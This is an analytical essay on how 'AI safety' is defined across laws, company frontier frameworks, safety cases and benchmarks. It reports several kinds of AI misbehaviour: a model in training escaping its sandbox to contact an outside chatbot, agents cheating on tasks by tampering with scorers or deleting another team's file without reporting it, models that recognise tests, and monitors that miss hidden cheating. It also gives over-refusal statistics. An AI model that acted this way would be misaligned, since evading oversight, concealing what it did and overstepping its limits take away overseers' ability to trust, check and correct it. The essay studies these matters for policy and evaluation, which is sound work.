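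The clearest problem is uncertainty about duties. The EU acknowledged this when it rewrote "safety component" two years after adopting the Act. A lift manufacturer that had guessed wrong under the old wording would have either paid for an unnecessary assessment or skipped a required one. The term "loss of control" creates the same uncertainty in California and will in New York.

A broad word may also make a law easier to attack. Someone who objected to the civil-rights parts of Biden's order had a reason to oppose all of it, including the parts about biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but this is weak evidence that its breadth was the problem, because a president can revoke a narrow order just as easily.

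SB 1047 counts against the idea, because it defined its harms quite narrowly and Newsom still vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused on the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. An engineer might well agree.

Narrow definitions can also mislead people if the law gives them a broad name. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If thieves copied two models, an agent broke into a company, and chatbots encouraged ten teenagers to self-harm in one year, the report could still record no critical safety incidents. A newspaper that concluded "no AI safety incidents in California" would be confusing the legal definition with the ordinary meaning.

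Legislators could reduce this problem by choosing more exact names. "Catastrophic AI incident" would describe most of SB 53's list better than "critical safety incident" does, although the list also includes a single injury after a loss of control, which is not a catastrophe. Legislators would probably lose some support, since fewer voters are likely to care about a law on catastrophic AI incidents than about one on AI safety.

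*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world. New York, for example, has already copied the law's incident definition. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions by January 2027, but those three only concern which models and developers the law covers. The definition that did not cover the Hugging Face break-in is not among them, so legislators would have to address that problem themselves.

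### "Safety incidents" under consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating safety incidents without an AI safety statute. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which an agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the inquiry began that summer.

Each FTC subpoena is more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the inquiry cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers.

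The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is partly interested in what the companies told customers. In a deception case, the agency would ask what a reasonable customer understood the company to mean by "safe" and whether that was true, so it would not need its own definition of the word.

Consumer law can hold a company to the ordinary meaning of a word even if its engineers use a narrower one. Suppose a company advertises its AI agents as safe because they rarely write harmful text. A small business buys one to manage its accounts, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers. The company might say that "safe" referred only to harmful text, but that defence would be weak if most customers had taken it to mean that the agents would not attack anyone.

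The approach has limits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it is not clear that this harmed consumers, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Curi writes that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, but the agency's power over unfair and deceptive practices does not require companies to prove that a model is safe before they release it.

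## What do AI companies promise when they promise safety?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU build on policies that AI companies first wrote for themselves, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company usually makes its safety promises in four kinds of document, and a reader can't tell from the word "safety" alone which kind a promise comes from.

A frontier safety framework deals with catastrophic risks. It states which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and which protections the company will add if it finds them. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model. A behaviour specification describes how the model itself should act, including when it should refuse. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Security commitments, often part of the framework, aim to prevent the theft of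 a model's weights.

AI companies mostly use "safety" in the alignment and security senses in their frameworks and in the moderation sense in their usage policies, but they do not always separate these senses. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI filed both a tool for stopping AI workloads and new protections for teenagers under *safety* in its newsroom.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House under the headings "safety", "security" and "trust". They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. They also promised research on bias, discrimination and privacy, which came under "trust", not "safety".

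At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made narrower promises. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks and set thresholds above which those risks would be "intolerable". If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. OpenAI offered the framework it had adopted the year before as an example of such a framework.

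The Seoul signatories use the engineering term "intolerable" for risks above a limit. Engineers base that limit on the values of society, whereas the signatories set their own, with outside advice where they thought it appropriate.

### Five frameworks compared

The present version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research, but no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lower of the two weapons thresholds if it significantly helps someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

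The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before releasing it, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

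Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published the other frameworks in the table in 2025.

| Company and version | Severe risks covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them |
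| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud | Senior decision-makers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse; loss of control | Staff named as "risk owners" |

All five cover biological weapons. Meta's also lists fraud and scams as catastrophic cyber risks if they cause widespread economic damage. None covers hate speech or discrimination, which the companies leave to their usage policies and behaviour specifications. Anthropic says catastrophic risks are not the only important ones, and that it addresses others through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

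Usage policies can be broad. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in health and finance, and adds controls for cases where its model, Claude, takes physical actions by itself. An engineer would look at these parts of a company's promises first. The health rules would cover a hospital chatbot that gives wrong drug doses, but none of the frameworks in the table would.

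The word "catastrophic" means different things in different documents. Under California's SB 53, a single incident that kills more than 50 people can qualify. Anthropic uses the term in its policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the legal definition in separate compliance documents. If terrorists used expert help from a model to kill 60 people with a nerve agent, the attack would be catastrophic under SB 53 but probably not under Anthropic's policy.

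### A promise that depends on competitors

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. After later revisions, the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026).

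Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, and it has not yet matched them. If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

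To test this argument with invented numbers, suppose that five developers each independently impose a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year. The combined chance is about 4.9 per cent, and it falls to about 3.9 per cent if one of them stops. As Anthropic says, stopping alone leaves most of the risk in place. But cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a percentage point is a very large gain, so the argument against pausing holds only if the other four would become more dangerous as a result. That may be true, but it is much harder to show than that most of the risk would remain.

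The policy guards against self-serving use of this reasoning. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's mission, must both approve the risk report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it without them.

### How persuasion moved to another document

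OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, autonomous models and persuasion. Staff graded each model from low to critical, and OpenAI would not release one that still scored high after safeguards. When it assessed GPT-4o in 2024, only persuasion reached medium.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

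This is a reasonable way to sort risks, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is released. Propaganda usually works over weeks, through many messages, and a company can close the accounts that send it.

Critics still thought the move was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who co-wrote the 1994 paper on a formal first law of robotics, told Fortune so, pointing to the growing persuasive power of language models. The move also meant that OpenAI would check whether customers had broken a usage policy, which it can only find out afterwards, rather than assess how persuasive a model was before release.

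For example, suppose 5 million voters ask a chatbot about an election, and its training has made it lean slightly towards one candidate. If it changes the votes of 2 in every 1,000, that is 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. Nobody was injured, and no customer ran a campaign, so investigators who look for networks of fake accounts would find nothing. The Model Spec prohibits the model from pushing political views, but somebody still has to test whether it complies. The old framework might also have missed the problem if its tests measured how well the model argued when asked, and not whether it favored a candidate unprompted.

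OpenAI took up the risk again in May 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the systemic risks the company assesses under Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. OpenAI therefore treats manipulation as a serious risk in the list it keeps for regulators but not in its own list.

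Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Anthropic leaves influence operations to its usage policy. Anthropic has found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. In October 2026, it gathered its rules on influence operations into one section.

OpenAI's list may change again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. The monitoring OpenAI introduced at that time adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs.

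### Safety cases, from oil rigs to language models

A safety case is supposed to show that the steps a company said it would take in its framework have worked. It makes a claim, such as "this vessel is acceptably safe to operate", argues for it by breaking it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each of those. Someone who did not write the safety case then looks for flaws in it.

Britain's nuclear industry developed safety cases after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. The best-known argument for them comes from the Piper Alpha oil platform, which exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and since the 1990s the regulator has had to accept it before the installation can operate. The burden of proof is on the operator to show that the installation is safe.

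AI companies have gradually adopted the idea of a safety case. Anthropic's 2024 policy drew on safety-case methods, and its current one calls for developers to make a "strong argument" that they have contained a risk. Anthropic used to prescribe lists of controls for future models but now considers such lists too rigid. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

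OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, makes safety cases part of a three-stage process: research, use by staff, and release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes four layers of protection: the model's alignment, a sandbox that confines it, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on the sandbox and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff can use a model, it may have access to the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

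OpenAI also gives times, as an engineer would ask. On 20 September a model in training found a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor noticed this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically.

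Those 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI has used a team of 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If nobody raised the alarm for 15 minutes, a team of that size would do 2,500 agent-hours of work in the meantime.

### A pressure vessel beside a frontier model

The vessel is the one from the chapter on engineering standards. The model's column simplifies Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which makes eight main claims about misaligned models, with sub-claims and a list of limitations.

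| | Pressure vessel | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It bursts less than once in 20,000 years | Misalignment is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe |
| Argument | Pressure reaches the limit once a decade, and the relief system fails on at most 1 demand in 2,000 | The model has little ability to act covertly, probably has no hidden dangerous goals, and would probably be caught if it did |
| Evidence | Failure counts from similar valves; regular tests of the whole chain | Tests of ability; alignment assessments; experience with earlier models; monitoring |
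| Challenge | An independent assessor, and for some sites a regulator | Staff feedback; some outside review |

Engineers know roughly how often the pressure in a vessel rises, for example once a decade, because they have watched many vessels for a long time. Nobody has a comparable record of how often a frontier model would attempt sabotage if it had the chance, and each new model may differ from the last.

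The main claims in Anthropic's report also state likelihoods in words. It is "very unlikely" that a model has severe hidden misalignment that shows up everywhere, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it did. If a reader takes these to mean 5 per cent and 60 per cent, the chance of a misaligned model that the safeguards fail to stop is:

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

One reading of "very unlikely" gives 2 per cent. Another reader might take it to mean 0.1 per cent, which gives 0.04 per cent. Both readings are correct, but the results differ by a factor of 50. For the vessel, a factor of ten is enough to change the required safety integrity level.

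Tests can only partly show how often a model will misbehave. If a model behaves well in all 10,000 test tasks, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 task in 3,300. A company whose staff give it a million tasks a day could still see 300 failures a day. This estimate also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as at work. Unlike a valve, a model may recognise that it is being tested, and Anthropic lists among its limitations that this may happen more often than the company believes.

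The vessel's engineers also have to show that their protections don't fail together. If each of OpenAI's four layers missed one dangerous action in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only 1 in 10,000 would get past all four. But a model that had learned to hide its intentions could defeat the alignment tests and the monitors in the same way. Those two layers would then count as one, and 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions would get through.

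### What safety engineers object to

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, objects that AI safety cases mostly begin when a model is nearly finished. The objection applies less well to OpenAI's September proposal than to most of the work the paper surveyed, since OpenAI wants the documentation before training continues. But the proposal still starts with an existing model, whereas the designers of a pressure vessel can lower the risk before anyone builds anything, by choosing a weaker pump.

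*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and colleagues, objects more to the scope. They want a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) case that covers the whole system in the setting where people will use it, weighs safety against other ethical concerns, and follows the established norms of safety engineering. They treat the novel dangers of frontier models as one part of that case. A company that sells a general-purpose model can reasonably answer that it does not know every setting where the model will be used. A hospital that buys the model knows its own setting, but it will need information about the model that only the developer has.

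Defenders of the companies' efforts reply that even an imperfect case exposes its assumptions, as Anthropic's report does. One of its eight claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. Every safety assessment relies on that assumption, but few state it. Because Anthropic's report does, critics can challenge it directly.

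A safety case can be badly written and badly checked, though. A British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and that they had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Anyone who read the document closely could have seen these gaps, but the people responsible for checking it did not read it closely.

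So the reply is right only if someone competent reads the case and can act on what they find. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure workspace on its premises. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but objects that they do not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

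Anthropic's rules require that reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there, and allow them to publish their disagreements. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, although the trust can request one at any time. Reviewers cannot block a release. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to make arguments about risk and which arguments are good enough.

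## What do AI safety benchmarks measure?

Much of the evidence in a company's safety case comes from tests, many of them benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items for scoring how safely a model behaves. Since every model gets the same items, a hospital can compare two models before it buys one, and a developer can check whether a new version has improved. But one benchmark may test for insults, another for cheating and another for help with a pathogen, and people may call any of these results a "safety score".

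### What 210 benchmarks test

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and compares them with the methods of safety engineering. It uses the broad definition of AI safety from *What Is AI Safety?*, which covers all four senses. The work it cites includes tests for toxic text, videos of road accidents, tasks in which an agent repairs security flaws, and checks for bias in facial recognition.

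They then coded each benchmark by hand, recording which risks it covers, how it turns results into numbers, and how it connects those numbers to harm in the world. The first of these gave a lopsided result:

| What the benchmark can find | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with test items written in advance | 170 (81%) |
| New examples of risks that people partly understand | 33 |
| Problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely tested as safety | 5 |
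| Failures that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

This is less alarming than it looks, because engineers also spend much of their testing on failures they already know about, such as sticking valves, and nobody can write a fixed test item for a failure nobody has thought of. The two exceptions therefore had to explore, for example by having a language model write new tests or letting several models interact. Still, a good score on a benchmark from the first row is weak evidence about failures outside its list.

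The treatment of severity is harder to defend. In 166 of the benchmarks (79 per cent), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Suppose one model answers 2 of 100 forbidden requests with insults, and another answers 2 of 100 with working bomb recipes. Both have a failure rate of 2 per cent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. Yu and colleagues found that 14 of these had a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. In the rest, the levels were based on the researchers' own judgement or labels from a language model, or no reason was given.

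The review also found that 143 benchmarks (68 per cent) use single exchanges, in which a tester sends one message and scores one reply. These benchmarks would miss a chatbot that discourages self-harm in its first reply but encourages it after three weeks of conversation.

Yu and colleagues say their counts show trends and are not precise measurements. The percentages are also averages over very different tests. A pass or fail rate may be fine for a test with only two outcomes, such as whether an agent can break into one particular computer.

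### From a score to an exposure

A refusal rate does not show how often a problem will come up, because that also depends on what people ask. Yu and colleagues suggest combining the two:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests that are of this kind

Two of the categories they work through show the effect:

| | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | about 5.9% | 1.15% |
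| Violence | 84.8% | about 0.8% | 0.12% |

The refusal rates are close, but the model would answer about 11,500 sexual requests in every million messages and only about 1,200 violent ones. (One of the paper's own tables has the refusal rates and results of these two categories in each other's rows. Its violence row therefore gives an exposure of 0.0115 where the inputs multiply to about 0.0015, and its sexual content row gives 0.0012 instead of about 0.009. A figure in the appendix has the correct pairs.)

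The formula assumes that the model refuses requests from real users as often as it refuses requests in the benchmark. The rate for real users could be higher or lower, because testers may write blunter or cleverer requests than most people do.

Exposure measures how often the model goes along with a request. Risk in the engineering sense depends on how likely and how severe the resulting harm is, so even a perfect estimate of exposure would not measure risk. Many of the 11,500 sexual requests might come from adults who want a love scene for a novel. If one of the 1,200 violent requests came from someone planning an attack, violence could easily be the greater risk despite its lower exposure.

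To get closer to risk, Yu and colleagues extend the calculation for one kind of harm, the reproduction of copyrighted text. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6 per cent of the copyright items. They assume that about 1 per cent of real queries are relevant, that about 0.2 per cent of infringements lead to legal action, and that a medium-sized platform gets 3.6 million queries a year:

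0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.43 legal cases a year

At average damages of $31,591 per case, this comes to about $13,600 a year, which they round to $10,000. They also give a high-severity figure of $2.9 million per case, which would raise the annual total to about $1.25 million but leave the benchmark score at 0.6 per cent.

Several of the inputs are uncertain. The 1 per cent is the share of all queries that look like jailbreaks, and most jailbreaks are presumably not attempts to get copyrighted text. The rate of legal action comes from court cases and takedown notices, but a publisher can find a pirated book on a website much more easily than in a private chat. The paper presents the result as an illustration, which seems right. The result is mainly useful for showing a company which numbers it would need to collect.

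### Which chatbot is worse for a suicidal teenager?

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark that comes closer to the engineering sense than most. It covers American teenagers who talk to chatbots about their mental health. Some test messages disclose a problem directly, while others hint at it, hide it in role-play or reveal it over several turns. The researchers weighted each scenario by a clinical scale of severity and used survey data to estimate how common each problem is. A language model graded the replies. An expert checked 30 items, and the model's grades exactly matched the expert's on 77 per cent of them.

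In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both scored below "good" 12.5 per cent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5.

The difference comes mostly from the number of users. According to the study, 59 per cent of the teenagers use ChatGPT and 3 per cent use Claude, a ratio of about 20. Since the burden differs by a factor of only 14, Claude's replies must have been somewhat worse on average, once severity is included. A health official who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should start with ChatGPT, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots can ignore the factor of 14, because it mostly reflects how many teenagers use each one.

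The exact ratios are uncertain because the paper's number of interactions for Google's Gemini is roughly twice what its own formula gives from Gemini's share of users. As the paper makes clear, the study estimates potential harm and does not count teenagers who were hurt.

### A content benchmark

Most of the better-known benchmarks measure safety in one of the other three senses. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry association MLCommons, measures it in the moderation sense. It has a set of prompts for each of its hazard categories, such as hate and self-harm. A separate evaluator judges the model's responses, and MLCommons turns the judgements into grades.

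The method resembles a social network's content policy, applied to a chatbot's answers instead of posts. It has the same limits, because somebody has to decide where each category begins. *AILuminate* classifies bias as an additional hazard, so a good grade in the standard categories is not evidence that a model treats job applicants fairly.

### A test for cheating

Gray Swan, a security startup, runs a benchmark that is closer to the alignment sense of safety. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and is one of 17 benchmarks in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had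 to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

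The gap between the top and bottom scores is too large to be chance. Small differences near the top are harder to interpret because each score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model would score 4 per cent if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. A developer might fix the first problem in a week, but a model with the second could cheat on any task a customer gives it.

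Gray Swan classifies the benchmark under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks, although deleting a file is far less serious than a catastrophe. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August that gives the classification some support. In that research, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Severity is missing here too, and reports from users suggest how much it matters. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, graded by a language model. About 41 per cent involved no real damage, 38 per cent a minor, recoverable loss, and 3.4 per cent severe or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a wiped hard drive than a sloppy shortcut. Multiplying Gray Swan's rates by 3.4 per cent would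 therefore not give a valid estimate of risk.

### Can testers tell when a model has cheated?

Unlike a content benchmark, which scores text that anyone can read, a cheating benchmark depends on noticing something that may take up one line in a very long record. When Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own evaluations, it used a language model to read each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions, and checked this monitor against examples that people had found. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. America's NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported, but warns that its tool may have overlooked others.

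*Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes HackBench, Meta's test of how well AI models find cheating in records of AI agents doing research. It has 169 records, 41 with real cheating and 128 into which Meta's team inserted it. A typical record is more than a million characters long and contains one cheating command among a few hundred. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, got an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall, so a monitor with both at 65 per cent would miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of its alarms would be false. The models had to identify the exact command. Monitors that only flag whole runs may do better, because their task is easier.

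If a monitor misses a third of the cheating by every model, the measured cheating rates are all too low, but the ranking is still right. The ranking fails if some models hide their cheating better than others, because the most deceptive model could look like the most honest one. A content benchmark doesn't have this problem, since a model can't hide an insult from the person scoring the output.

One solution is to plant opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to a well-known set of coding tasks, so that a program can record whether an agent took one. The benchmark applies the "trip wire" idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but it leaves out any trick the agent invents.

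### A test of dangerous abilities

Safety tests in the security sense usually measure what a model could do for an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) reports such tests on a model sold in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company says it is somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

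A high score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, is a bad sign, or at least a mixed one. One Anthropic model had the strongest hacking abilities of any the company had released, which would help a criminal but also helps customers find flaws in their own software. The company uses the results to decide what protections to add, not to pass or fail the model.

An ability test also reveals little about what a customer will experience. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which is on general sale, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted users. Both should get the same score on a test of underlying ability, but Fable should score much higher on a test of refusals in these fields.

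### Why one model can be both first and last

Suppose testers compare a small model, a large model, and the same large model with filters that check each request and answer. They switch off the filters to measure the models' hacking ability. All the numbers are invented.

| | Small model | Large model | Large model with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests answered | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Runs with cheating | 2% | 6% | 6% |
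| Hacking tasks solved | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 2% | 9% |

The filtered model is the safest on the first row, and a social network might well choose it, but it ranks last on the final row. The small model is the safest on the second and third rows because it isn't capable enough to find many loopholes or break into many systems.

The last row measures over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first row. To detect over-refusal, researchers test models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a program that has frozen. XSTest, a 2023 test suite that Yu and colleagues cite, checks for refusals of such requests, or "exaggerated safety behaviours".

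Over-refusal is a practical problem for developers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85 per cent in August because too many were false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Whether this made the model less safe depends on how many of the newly allowed requests were dangerous, and a benchmark that counts only refusals doesn't measure this. Anthropic says the newer Fable 5.1 still blocks some benign requests because it wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking abilities.

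How much harm a refusal does also depends on where it happens. A biologist can usually find the answer elsewhere, but the driver whose car refused to stop had no alternative.

Rankings do not have to diverge, however. Gray Swan lists three recent models with scores for all of the following (lower is better):

| Model | Chemical weapons: attempts that broke the safeguards | Biological weapons: attempts that broke the safeguards | Runs with cheating |
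|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, perhaps because a developer that works hard on one kind of safety also works hard on the others. Three models from two companies are not enough to show this. The columns also don't measure over-refusal or underlying ability, and the order might well be different on those.

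### Do safety benchmarks just measure ability?

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests do not. It combined models' results on standard ability tests into a single "capabilities score", then checked how closely the same models' results on safety benchmarks tracked this score and the amount of computing used in training. If safety results rise almost perfectly in step with the capabilities score, the safety benchmark adds little information, and a company could present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the title.

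About half of the benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general ability. The relation varied by subject:

| Relation to general ability | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Alignment, oversight of AI systems, truthfulness, resistance to fixed attacks |
| Weak | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
| Negative | Sycophancy, risk of helping with weapons |

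The negative results mean that more capable models did worse. So a larger model could rise in a ranking for truthfulness and fall in one for weapons risk, even if its developer had worked on neither.

The study is strong evidence that improved scores don't always come from safety research, but it is a weaker argument that the scores have nothing to do with safety. If a hospital's chatbot gives fewer wrong drug doses because the new model is more capable, fewer patients are harmed, and an engineer would not care whether the improvement came from a safety team. The criticism matters most for safety in the alignment sense, where researchers worry about dangers that grow with a model's abilities and want to know whether protections are keeping up.

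*Safetywashing* also concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research and that measurement should replace it. The correlations do not support this conclusion, because a theory could be useful even if the benchmarks named after it are poor. The correlations also come from models from 2024 or earlier, and may not hold for agents that search for loopholes in their own tests.

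### In defence of narrow benchmarks

A narrow benchmark can still be useful. Engineers test a valve separately from the vessel, and the result is useful because everyone knows it applies only to the valve. A set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts can show a developer that last week's update broke a safeguard, which a broad assessment might take months to reveal. A fixed set of test items also allows a fair comparison between companies, which is difficult when each one designs its own tests. Yu and colleagues agree that benchmarks have revealed real weaknesses.

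They recommend that each benchmark state what it leaves out, which only 72 of the 210 (34 per cent) clearly do. Their example is a jailbreak benchmark that openly excludes manipulation over several turns, so someone deciding whether to release a chatbot knows what else to test. Far more of the benchmarks (94 per cent) acknowledge some kind of uncertainty, but a general disclaimer such as "no test can guarantee safety" doesn't help anyone choose the next test.

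A precise name may prevent more misunderstanding than a limitations section, which few people read. Gray Swan describes its cheating score as the "share of runs in which the agent cheated", and the headlines in InternetUA and Faisal were about cheating. If the company had published the same figure as a "safety score", readers could reasonably have thought that GPT-6.2 Astra was the safest model for a child to talk to, though none of the 25 scenarios was designed to test that.

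## Which harms were missed because each group meant something else?

A benchmark, law or company framework may leave out a harm that somebody else was supposed to deal with. If the harm then happens, the reason may be that this person or team did the job badly. To blame the word "safety", we need documents that show two things:

1. People knew about the harm or could have foreseen it.
2. Each team's definition of safety placed the harm outside its duties.

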